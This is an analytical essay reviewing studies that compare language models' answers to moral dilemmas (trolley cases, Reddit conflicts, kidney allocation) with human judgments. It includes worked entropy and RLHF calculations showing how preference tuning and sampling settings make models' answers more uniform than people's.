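If models are too decisive, making them less certain might bring them closer to people. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models by applying dropout to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. Dropout randomly switches off some of these connections. Developers normally use it only during training, to stop a model from depending too heavily on any one connection, but Kwon and colleagues switched off 5% or 10% of the connections while the models were answering.

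The study measured the effect in two ways. To measure distance from people, it had each model write answers to 10,000 dilemmas in which several attributes varied at once. To measure uncertainty, it used another 9,000 dilemmas, 1,000 for each attribute, started the model's answer with the word "Case", and recorded the probabilities that "1" or "2" came next.

With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people. Llama-3.1-70B's distance from people fell from 0.703 to 0.550, and the older Llama-3-70B's fell from 0.686 to 0.522, the best result of all. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing models' overconfidence makes their decisions more like people's. They also warn that dropout can worsen the match on some attributes, including age and species.

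Their measurements of uncertainty don't fit this explanation well. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers "Case 1" in a given dilemma, let $H$ be the binary entropy, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over dilemmas. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

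Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty within a dilemma, so it rises when models become less sure of their answers. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. With dropout, total entropy and mutual information rose, but conditional entropy barely changed, so on this measure the models were on average about as confident about each dilemma as they were without dropout.

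### A weaker preference for a label, or weaker preferences altogether?

Kwon and colleagues measured the entropy of the label a model answers with, "Case 1" or "Case 2", rather than the entropy of its moral choice. If the young appear equally often under each label, a model that ignores the labels will answer "Case 1" half the time overall, so its total entropy will be 1 bit no matter how strongly it favors the young. Total entropy below 1 bit is then a sign that the model prefers one label, and a rise in total entropy means this preference has weakened.

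The table shows four imaginary models that get the same age dilemma twice, with the groups swapping labels.

| Model | Chance of "Case 1" when it saves the young | Chance of "Case 1" when it saves the old | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | AMCE for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly favors the young | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
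| Mildly favors the young | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Confident but erratic | 0.9 or 0.1 at random | 0.9 or 0.1 at random | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |

If a model became less overconfident, for example by going from strongly to mildly favoring the young, its conditional entropy would rise and its mutual information would fall. That is not what happened. The reported pattern is consistent with a model that follows the label starting to follow the content of the dilemma. But it is also consistent with that model becoming erratic, choosing confidently but in a random direction each time. The entropies are identical in the two cases, while the AMCE is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

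Dropout could easily make choices erratic, because it switches off a different random set of connections each time. The formulas don't account for this randomness. Unless the researchers averaged over many random sets for each dilemma, some of the apparent dependence on the dilemma would be due to chance. Choices could then also vary more across repeated runs of one dilemma than the conditional entropy suggests, since each run would draw a new set.

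The distances partly support the idea that preferences simply weakened. About 20 of the 32 models started farther from people than the coin was, so weakening all their preferences enough would have brought them closer, whatever those preferences were. The average distance across all 32 fell from 1.30 to 1.16, close to the coin's 1.1. Some of the models that improved most also ended near that value. Qwen2.5-3B went from 1.66 to 1.16, and Qwen3-0.6B from 1.58 to 1.18.

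Shrinking preferences uniformly toward zero can't explain every model's change. Qwen3-8B originally preferred to save fewer people, but with dropout it preferred to save more. Shrinking can't reverse a preference, so dropout must have had another effect, and it plausibly made the model less biased toward one label. Uniform shrinking also can't explain why Llama-3.2-1B's distance from people rose from 1.17 to 1.29, which put it farther away than either its starting point or the coin.

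The two 70B Llama models ended well below 1.1, so they did not start choosing at random. A small reduction in exaggerated preferences could account for their improvement. If all of Llama-3.1-70B's AMCEs had been the same multiple of the human ones, shrinking them by about 8% would have cut the distance from 0.703 to 0.550. Its real AMCEs were less regular, but the example shows that the headline result doesn't require a large change in how the model decides.

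Some of the exaggeration may have come from the sampling settings. The Llama 3 and Qwen models answered at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach 90% of the total probability. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, a temperature of 0.6 turns an 80% preference for one case into a 91% preference. Top-p then discards the other case, and the model chooses the same one every time. Sampling at temperature 1 with top-p turned off would make such a model less decisive even without dropout, and would be a useful control.

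Kwon and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the labels by changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "Option A" and "Option B". Most of the improvement remained, although its size changed. Llama-3.2-3B's distance, for example, fell by 0.11 instead of 0.28. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the word "Case", but the models may still favor whichever option comes first, since a model that favors "1" may also favor "A".

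Three people also judged 100 of the dilemmas without knowing which version of Qwen3-1.7B had given which answers. The mean squared error between the model's answers and the average human choice fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, answering "50%" to everything would give an error of at most 0.25, so the model with dropout was no closer to these three people than a model with no preferences would be.

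Presenting every dilemma twice, with the groups swapped between labels, and averaging over many random dropouts would distinguish the two explanations. The AMCEs would move away from zero if the choices had come to depend on the content of the dilemma instead of the labels, and toward zero if the choices had become erratic.

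## Is the mismatch larger where people disagree more?

On everyday moral dilemmas, the gap between models and people grows as public opinion gets closer to an even split. Much of this growth is arithmetic, because any model that always gives the same answer to a dilemma will show it. There is much less evidence on sacrificial dilemmas.

### What uniform answers predict

Suppose a share $m$ of people give the more popular of two answers to a dilemma. A model that always gives that answer has a distance from people of $1-m$, the minority's share. Its distance is 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. The larger distance doesn't mean the model handles divisive dilemmas any worse, because it gives the more popular answer in both cases.

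A collapsed model can also settle on the unpopular answer, and its distance is then $m$. If it takes the popular side in a fraction $k$ of dilemmas, its average distance is

$$D = k(1-m) + (1-k)m = (1-m) + (1-k)(2m-1)$$

The last term is the added distance from taking the minority side. Each such choice adds 0.90 where 95% of people agree, but only 0.10 where 55% do. Near an even split, a collapsed model's distance is close to 0.5 whichever side it takes.

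Other kinds of mismatch produce a different pattern. The table compares three imaginary models. One always gives the majority's answer, one tosses a coin, and one exaggerates people's preferences by squaring the odds, so that a 3 to 1 majority becomes 9 to 1.

| Distance where the majority is... | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
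| Tosses a coin | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Squares people's odds | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Only the collapsed model's distance from human judgments keeps rising as people get closer to an even split. The model that exaggerates is farthest from people at middle levels of agreement. The collapsed model and the coin have the same average distance, so a study has to report distances at different levels of agreement to tell them apart.

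### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did report them in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments by commenters, an average of 32 per dilemma. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behavior acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason. The newest of the ten, o3-mini, came out in early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

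The distance between the models' and people's judgments was small on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models on dilemmas near an even split. On those near-even dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable". At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini came closest to people, with average distances of 0.23 to 0.25, while the other seven models averaged 0.29 to 0.34.

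The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore have an average distance of about 0.25, as in the table, so the OpenAI models did about as well overall as that model would. But their distance rose less steeply as disagreement increased than that model's would. In the most divisive band, the minority is at least 40%, so a model with one fixed answer per dilemma would have a distance of at least 0.40. The OpenAI models' distance there was 0.34, so they must have varied their answers to some of these dilemmas.

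The language models' average distance was nearly the same as that of a model that always follows the majority, so they must have done slightly worse than it on the other dilemmas, at roughly 0.22 compared with 0.20. Russo and colleagues conclude that alignment deteriorates sharply as human disagreement increases. The distances do grow sharply, but compared with the majority-following model, the language models did best on the most divisive dilemmas.

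At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer every time, so its distance can be used to estimate how often it sided with the minority. GPT-4o-mini's distance was 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.41, both well above the 0.25 of a model that always sides with the majority. If the models were equally likely to side with the minority at every level of human agreement, GPT-4o-mini did so on about 18% of dilemmas and Claude on about 32%. If they did so more often on divisive dilemmas, the percentages must be higher, because each minority choice there adds less to the distance.

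Sampling error also makes the mismatch larger where people disagree more. With 32 human answers and 32 model answers, even a model whose true shares were identical to people's would have a measured distance of about 0.10 near an even split and 0.04 where 95% agree. Sampling error is therefore a small part of the 0.34.

### Personas, panels and reasons

Russo and colleagues also tested whether giving the models personas would close the gap. In one version, they drew an age and gender from those that Reddit users had stated. In another, they estimated commenters' age, gender and politics from the forums where the commenters posted. The average distances were 0.29 and 0.27, no smaller than those of the OpenAI models without personas. Differences in these traits are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, unless the models played the personas badly.

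The researchers also tested a panel, using one of the ten models for each judgment. Its average distance was 0.22, only 0.01 lower than the best single model's, and about 0.30 near an even split. Comparing the panel with the ten models' average distance of 0.29 overstates its achievement. Apart from sampling error, the distance of the pooled shares can't exceed that average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

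The models' reasons were narrower than people's too. Using a language-model classifier, Russo and colleagues extracted the values mentioned in each reason and grouped them into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in models' reasons, compared with 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so models mostly cited the values that are popular with people, but much more often. The difference in variety was largest on the divisive dilemmas. (The researchers also built a prompting method from the human values, called Dynamic Moral Profiling, and report that it brings the models' verdicts closer to people's.)

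A narrow range of reasons can still produce different verdicts, since two people can both appeal to autonomy and reach opposite conclusions. The classifier may also have made more mistakes on informal Reddit comments than on the models' tidier prose, which would make people's reasons look more varied than they are.

### How far to trust the Reddit figures

Russo and colleagues warn that Reddit commenters are not representative of the public, since they are online and comfortable discussing personal matters there. Commenters can also read one another's replies before they write, so 32 comments are not 32 independent opinions.

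A more serious problem is that people and models judged different texts. To keep models from recalling the original threads, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's language, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognized as coming from the forum. A retelling can leave out the detail that turned commenters against the poster. The question also differed, since commenters decided whether someone was "the asshole" and models were asked whether the behavior was morally acceptable. These differences could produce some of the distance even if models reasoned exactly as commenters do.

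The researchers also dropped comments saying that everyone was at fault, that nobody was, or that there was too little information. They say the two verdicts they kept made up 98.6% of the total, but they also put those verdicts at 63% and 27%, which add up to only 90%. If the dropped comments were the other 10%, the data would understate how many people refused to take a side.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

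Kidney allocation gives a cleaner comparison because people and models get nearly the same descriptions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models choices from earlier human experiments, in which two patients need the only available kidney. In one set of 14 pairs, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. People went against the majority's choice in 17.3% of answers. The eight models with reported figures went against their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of runs.

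A model that always followed the human majority would have an average distance of 0.17 on these pairs. Some models also chose the less popular option. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents, while most people chose the one with more.

Another experiment suggests how models can be so consistent where people are divided. People and models chose between two patients, each of whom was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 people generally favored the younger patient, but some chose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favored the lighter drinker.

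Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker can be difficult for someone who weighs age against drinking, but a model that compares age first will give the same answer on every run.

However, the rules that these models followed consistently within a setup depended partly on that setup. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier choices. When Dickerson and colleagues removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever was labeled Patient A.

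The most direct test used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues, whose participants had answered some of them repeatedly. When one patient was better in every respect, usually more than 90% of people made the same choice, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted and people were divided, most models often favored the patient that most people did not. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours he could work afterward, and less to time on the waiting list. The mismatch was therefore larger where people disagreed, partly because the models' answers were uniform and partly because the models weighed the facts differently.

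### Indecision and random variation

When a question has only two options, the answers don't show who couldn't decide. When people in Dickerson and colleagues' source experiment could flip a coin instead of choosing, they did so at similar rates across most pairs of patients. The models rarely flipped the coin, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did so most often, flipped it less than people did. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

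At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose to flip the coin, but they often produced gibberish, and the researchers had to resample until they got a clear decision. These coin flips are therefore hard to interpret as moral uncertainty. Four smaller models started to flip the coin after training on human choices, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had made a decision without flipping.

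A model's answers don't necessarily vary on the same choices that divide people. Gemini 2.5 Pro split 58 to 42 between a 55-year-old who had two drinks a day and two dependents and an 18-year-old who didn't drink and had no dependents. Every other model chose the 18-year-old in at least 93% of 60 runs. DeepSeek-R1 was most divided on a different pair, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer every time. A model's mixed answers may therefore show only which choices are close for that model.

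People also differ in consistent ways across questions. Someone who puts age first in one pair will probably do so in another. For each of 132 people, Dickerson and colleagues gave models 20 of the person's choices and asked them to predict 20 more. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most with the examples, from 58% to 64% accuracy, while GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82%, so the examples contained enough information to predict a person's choices.

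They conclude that a model's randomness can't substitute for differences between people. The prediction test is indirect evidence for this, because it measures whether a model can imitate a particular person, not what its random runs are like. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model could match the human share on every pair without any run resembling one person's set of choices.

### Ambiguous dilemmas and newer models

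Sauter and Schirmer's comparison of 22 models includes more recent ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its dilemmas require someone to break a moral rule or accept a harm, and some resemble sacrificial dilemmas. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of their kidnappers. The human survey was small, with 132 people, most of them young and European, answering 20 dilemmas. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so the share of people choosing an option in a given version is typically based on about 33 answers.

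On 60% of these dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were that divided on at most 20% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average distance from people was 0.31. GPT-5.1's was 0.41, more than a coin flip would give. A coin flip's distance would be at most 0.20 on the 60% of dilemmas that divided people and at most 0.50 on the rest, so its average could not exceed 0.32.

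The model with the highest majority agreement was not the closest to people in distance. Sauter and Schirmer classified each answer share as for breaking the rule, against it, or ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini fell in the same category as people on 65% of dilemmas, the most of any model, and had a distance of 0.27. Llama 2 7B matched on only 30%, about what guessing among three categories would give, yet its distance was 0.25. Its answer shares were often near 50%, which keeps a model fairly close to a divided public even if it doesn't distinguish the dilemmas that divide people from those that don't.

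The dilemmas come from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), in which Scherrer and colleagues separated clear-cut scenarios from ambiguous ones. Sauter and Schirmer report that models available then gave answers near 50% on the ambiguous scenarios, whereas most newer models clearly favor one option, usually the one that follows the rule. Some of the older models' apparent uncertainty may have been an artifact. Both studies average over the order of the options, so a bias toward whichever option came first would look like an even split.

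In some cases where people largely agreed, including routine actions by institutions, many models were more cautious than people were. Opposing the majority puts a model furthest from human judgments in these cases, so a few such cases can flatten the increase in distance with disagreement that collapse predicts.

The other versions of each dilemma added or changed a detail. People's support for breaking the rule rose by 12 percentage points when the person in danger became a relative or friend, and by 8 points when the text spelled out the good consequences. Most models' answers shifted more with the consequences than with the relationship. Where a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, the changes had a large effect on people's judgments but very little effect on the models' answers.

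### What carries over to sacrificial dilemmas

The arithmetic applies to any dilemma with two options, including the trolley cases. When Himmelreich described these cases in full, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed the man. These answers are much farther from those of the Moral Machine respondents on the footbridge case, which divided people, than on the switch case. They are equally far on both cases from the answers of Hauser and colleagues' respondents, who agreed equally strongly on both. Whether the mismatch differs between the two cases therefore depends on which respondents GPT-4o is compared with.

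GPT-3.5's answers in the replication by Park and colleagues also roughly fit the pattern. They were further from people's answers on the switch case, where people disagreed more, but this was partly because the model leaned toward the answer that a minority of people gave.

The three small models that Hatemo and colleagues tested with personas fit the trend less well. People in their data were much more divided on the footbridge case than on the switch case, but only Ministral's distance from human judgments was clearly larger on the footbridge case. The personas may have added variety that the models would otherwise lack, so these results are weak evidence against the trend.

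Two or three cases are too few to establish a trend either way. A proper test would ask a model many times about each of dozens of sacrificial dilemmas, with human majorities ranging from 50% to nearly 100%. Engel and colleagues' 41 vignettes come closest to this, and a good start would be to compare the distance between model and human answers on each vignette with how much people agreed on it.

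Some findings from the other studies are less likely to apply to the classic trolley cases. The lean toward "acceptable" in the Reddit data may come from a tendency to reassure whoever is asking, which has no obvious counterpart in the switch case. Models more plausibly decide by a single attribute in the Moral Machine dilemmas, where GPT-4 nearly always saved the larger group, than in the classic cases. A model that decided only by the number of deaths would push the man as readily as it pulls the lever, and GPT-4o did not.

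## Does preference tuning narrow the range of answers?

A short calculation shows how preference tuning can turn a model that splits its answers 70/30 into one that nearly always gives the same answer. Experiments also find that post-trained models usually predict human choices less well than their base models. But most of these experiments compare a base model with a finished assistant, which measures the effect of all post-training, not just preference tuning, and none reports that comparison for the switch or footbridge case. That preference tuning makes trolley answers uniform is therefore inferred from the calculation and from results on other questions.

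### How a 70/30 split becomes nearly unanimous

In preference tuning, a developer adjusts a model to earn a high reward while keeping it close to the model it started from. Without the second aim, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

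$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's, and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ is the weight on this divergence.

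Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability $p_0$ and the tuned model with probability $q$. The objective is then

$$J(q) = q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The tuned odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward.

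The difference in reward between answers A and B comes from the raters' preferences. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers A to B with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, so the odds of preferring A are $e^{r_A - r_B}$. If 70% of raters prefer A, the odds are 7 to 3 and the difference in reward is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

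If the starting model and the raters both favor A by 70 to 30, then with $\beta = 1$ the tuned odds are $7/3 \times 7/3$, or about 5.4 to 1, and the tuned model answers A 84% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second factor becomes $(7/3)^{10}$, which is about 4,800, and the tuned model answers A more than 99.9% of the time.

The parameter $\beta$ acts on the raters' odds as temperature acts on a model's odds, raising them to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows the results for other starting points.

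| Starting model's share for A | Raters who prefer A | Tuned share for A, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | 95% | 2% |

Tuning doesn't always narrow the answers. In the third row, the starting model and the raters lean in opposite directions, and with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model splits evenly. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tuned model reproduces the raters' split in general only if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model is evenly divided. (The 70% in the third row is a coincidence.)

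Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the tuned model gives almost no weight to a minority's preferences, and they trace it to a starting model that heavily favors one answer. In the last row, most raters prefer B, but with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model almost always answers A because it did so before tuning. To check how common such starting points are, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often gave one response in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length is part of the reason. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. Length shouldn't matter much in a trolley survey where both answers are a single letter.

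*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse, and that the penalty for leaving the starting model only resists it. The formula allows for both explanations, because a lopsided starting model matters most when $\beta$ is large and the reward matters most when $\beta$ is small. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

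The penalty keeps answers from disappearing entirely, but it can still leave them very rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that every option keeps some probability if the starting model gave it some, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In the 70/30 example with $\beta = 0.1$, the minority answer appears in about one run in 11,000. A researcher who ran the model 1,000 times would have a 91% chance of never seeing it.

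### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may not reach it. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training maximizes the objective exactly. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. The formula also covers direct preference optimization, whose inventors derived it from the same solution, but training with that method may fall short of the solution too.

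The 70/30 split among raters is not an extreme assumption. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two well-known projects, in which raters judged all kinds of responses. Two raters drawn at random from a 70/30 population would disagree 42% of the time, but a moral dilemma may well divide people more than the average prompt does.

The calculation also assumes, less realistically, that raters compare only the answers "pull" and "don't pull". They usually compare whole responses, which also differ in length, tone and clarity, and they may prefer a response that sets out both sides to one that reaches a verdict. The reward difference between the two verdicts could therefore be much larger or smaller than 0.85, or could favor the answer that most raters reject. The calculation shows what would happen if the reward difference were known, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what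 reward GPT-4o's training gave to the answer "pull".

Preference tuning usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rather than from a base model. If instruction tuning had already moved a model's answers from a 70/30 split to 95/5, preference tuning couldn't narrow them much further.

Collecting more comparisons gives a more accurate estimate of the 0.85, but the tuned model is still at 84% or 99.9% instead of 70%. The reward is also the same whether 70% of raters always prefer A or every rater prefers A 70% of the time, so even a perfect reward model couldn't distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistency.

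### Predicting people with base and post-trained models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons of language models with public opinion. It compared the models' probabilities with people's answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Xiao and colleagues cite its finding that models often put over 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion. Those models are several generations old, but more recent comparisons suggest the gap between base and post-trained models has not closed.

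The largest of these is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It uses transcripts of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, to measure how much probability models gave to what each participant did next. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models nearly always predicted people worse than their base models did. The average gap (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

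These effects are small, since researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people. These models all come from one company, so the trend may reflect its methods.

Binz and colleagues conclude that less varied answers can't be the only reason post-trained models do worse. Their argument depends on how two scores differ. The main score, the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each human response, heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Accuracy only measures how often the model's most probable answer matched the person's.

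Suppose that 70% of people choose A. A model that splits 70/30 has an average penalty of 0.61, one that splits 84/16 has 0.67, and one that gives A a probability of 99.99% has 2.76. All three have an accuracy of 70%, because A is the most probable answer in each. If post-training only sharpened the models' probabilities, accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy fell in the experiments with a fixed set of choices, so post-training must sometimes have changed which answer was most probable.

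This is a good argument that determinism isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that determinism is a minor one, since the fall in accuracy could account for a small part of the gap or most of it. GPT-3.5's trolley answers had the same two kinds of error. They were too uniform on the footbridge case and leaned toward the minority answer on the switch case.

The data include some moral choices, such as Moral Machine dilemmas and the questions Cheung, Maier and Lieder used to study preferences for inaction and for the word "no". Binz and colleagues report a gap in every domain, with the largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. They don't discuss moral judgment separately, so the averages are weak evidence about how large the effect is on moral dilemmas.

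The prediction task also differs from a survey because each prompt contained everything the participant had done earlier in the session, and the model had to predict that person's next response. If someone has saved the larger group ten times in a row, a confident prediction is reasonable even if the public is divided. A model could predict individuals well from their earlier responses and still predict the same answer for nearly everyone when given a dilemma with no history.

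Binz and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the participants improved predictions. Before each transcript, they put an imaginary interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis or questionnaire results, where known. The descriptions made almost no difference to either base or instruction-tuned models (d from −0.02 to 0.02), even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior. Personas did change the trolley answers in the study by Hatemo and colleagues, but changing a model's answers does not necessarily make it better at predicting the people described.

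Binz and colleagues found that a Llama model fine-tuned on data from earlier human experiments predicted people's behavior on new tasks better than its base model did. The damage from post-training therefore seems to come from what it usually rewards, rather than from extra training itself.

### Repeated games and single decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families predicted people's choices in multi-round games. The games included bargaining over money, deciding whether to believe a seller, negotiating a price and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to the available choices at each of 10,050 decisions, then correlated these with what people had done.

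Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. They still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so the chat format that post-trained models normally use didn't cause the result. Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models predict behavior that raters approve of, such as cooperation, while people also bluff and retaliate.

The result reversed when there was no history. On 2,416 games that people played only once, post-trained models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. On choices between lotteries, post-trained models won 62 to 28. They also did better in the first round of the longer bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but lost their advantage from the second round on.

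A trolley problem is a single decision with no history, and like the simplest games it appears in many textbooks, so Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a post-trained model should predict people's trolley answers better than its base model. They explain the reversal by noting that people in one-shot games often behave roughly as game theory recommends. It is less clear what standard would take the place of game theory in the footbridge case, where philosophers disagree about what one ought to do.

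Correlation also can't detect a loss of spread. Suppose that 60%, 70% and 80% of people act in three dilemmas, while a model acts in 20%, 50% and 80% of runs. The correlation is perfect, although the average distance is 0.20. A post-trained model can therefore score higher on correlation by ranking the dilemmas correctly, yet still give answers that are more one-sided than people's.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Both used the same collection of one-shot games, but Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in all their domains, including economic games. Their score penalizes overconfidence, whereas correlation mostly doesn't. If that accounts for the difference, post-trained models better identify which choices are popular but assign them too high a probability. However, the economic games domain also included repeated games, so the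 difference could instead come from the type of game.

### Consensus and divided questions

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of a group of people would choose each answer, then compared the estimates directly with the actual shares. The questions came from 20 datasets of human answers, ranging from opinion surveys to jokes and moral dilemmas. Their score, based on total variation distance, is 100 for a perfect match and 0 if the model's estimates are no closer to the human shares than an equal split between the options.

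In 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning helped most on questions where people agreed, raising the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942 across groups of questions. Tuning made the estimates worse once disagreement passed an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is an even split.

With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. In the Moral Machine data, 81% of people pull the lever and 51% push the man, so tuning should help on the switch case and hurt on the footbridge case. In *Many Labs 2*, the figures were 71% and 17%, so tuning should do the reverse. These predictions assume that trolley cases behave like the average of 20 very different datasets, which may be wrong.

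Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the good and bad effects of tuning statistically. Tuning raised the score by 4.72 points on average. They attribute a loss of 1.74 points to less varied estimates (lower entropy) and a gain of 6.46 to everything else, such as following instructions better. The calculation assumes that lower entropy itself reduces the score and that nothing else affects both entropy and the score.

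The researchers also tested the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' probabilities for the options, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. A tuned model may describe a division of opinion correctly and still give the same answer whenever someone asks it to choose. When Hu and colleagues read the tuned models' probabilities instead, every model scored much worse, in many cases far below zero. That result is more relevant to a trolley survey with repeated sampling, because those probabilities determine how often the model picks each option.

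### Which stage of training does it?

Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which stage of post-training changed the answers. SimBench includes three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developer published a version after each stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| SimBench score | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
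|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Preference tuning does not seem to be the main cause of the drop in score for the two larger models. At that stage, the score rose by 30 points for the 13B model and by 8.5 for the 32B model, and fell only for the smallest model. During instruction tuning, the score fell for all three.

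That first drop is hard to interpret because it coincides with the change from reading probabilities to asking for percentages. The later stages all used the same method, so the gains from preference tuning are easier to interpret. But a model could improve by getting better at estimating percentages, even if its own choices became less varied. The table is therefore evidence that preference tuning doesn't always make a model worse at describing human opinion, but it doesn't show how often each version would pull the lever.

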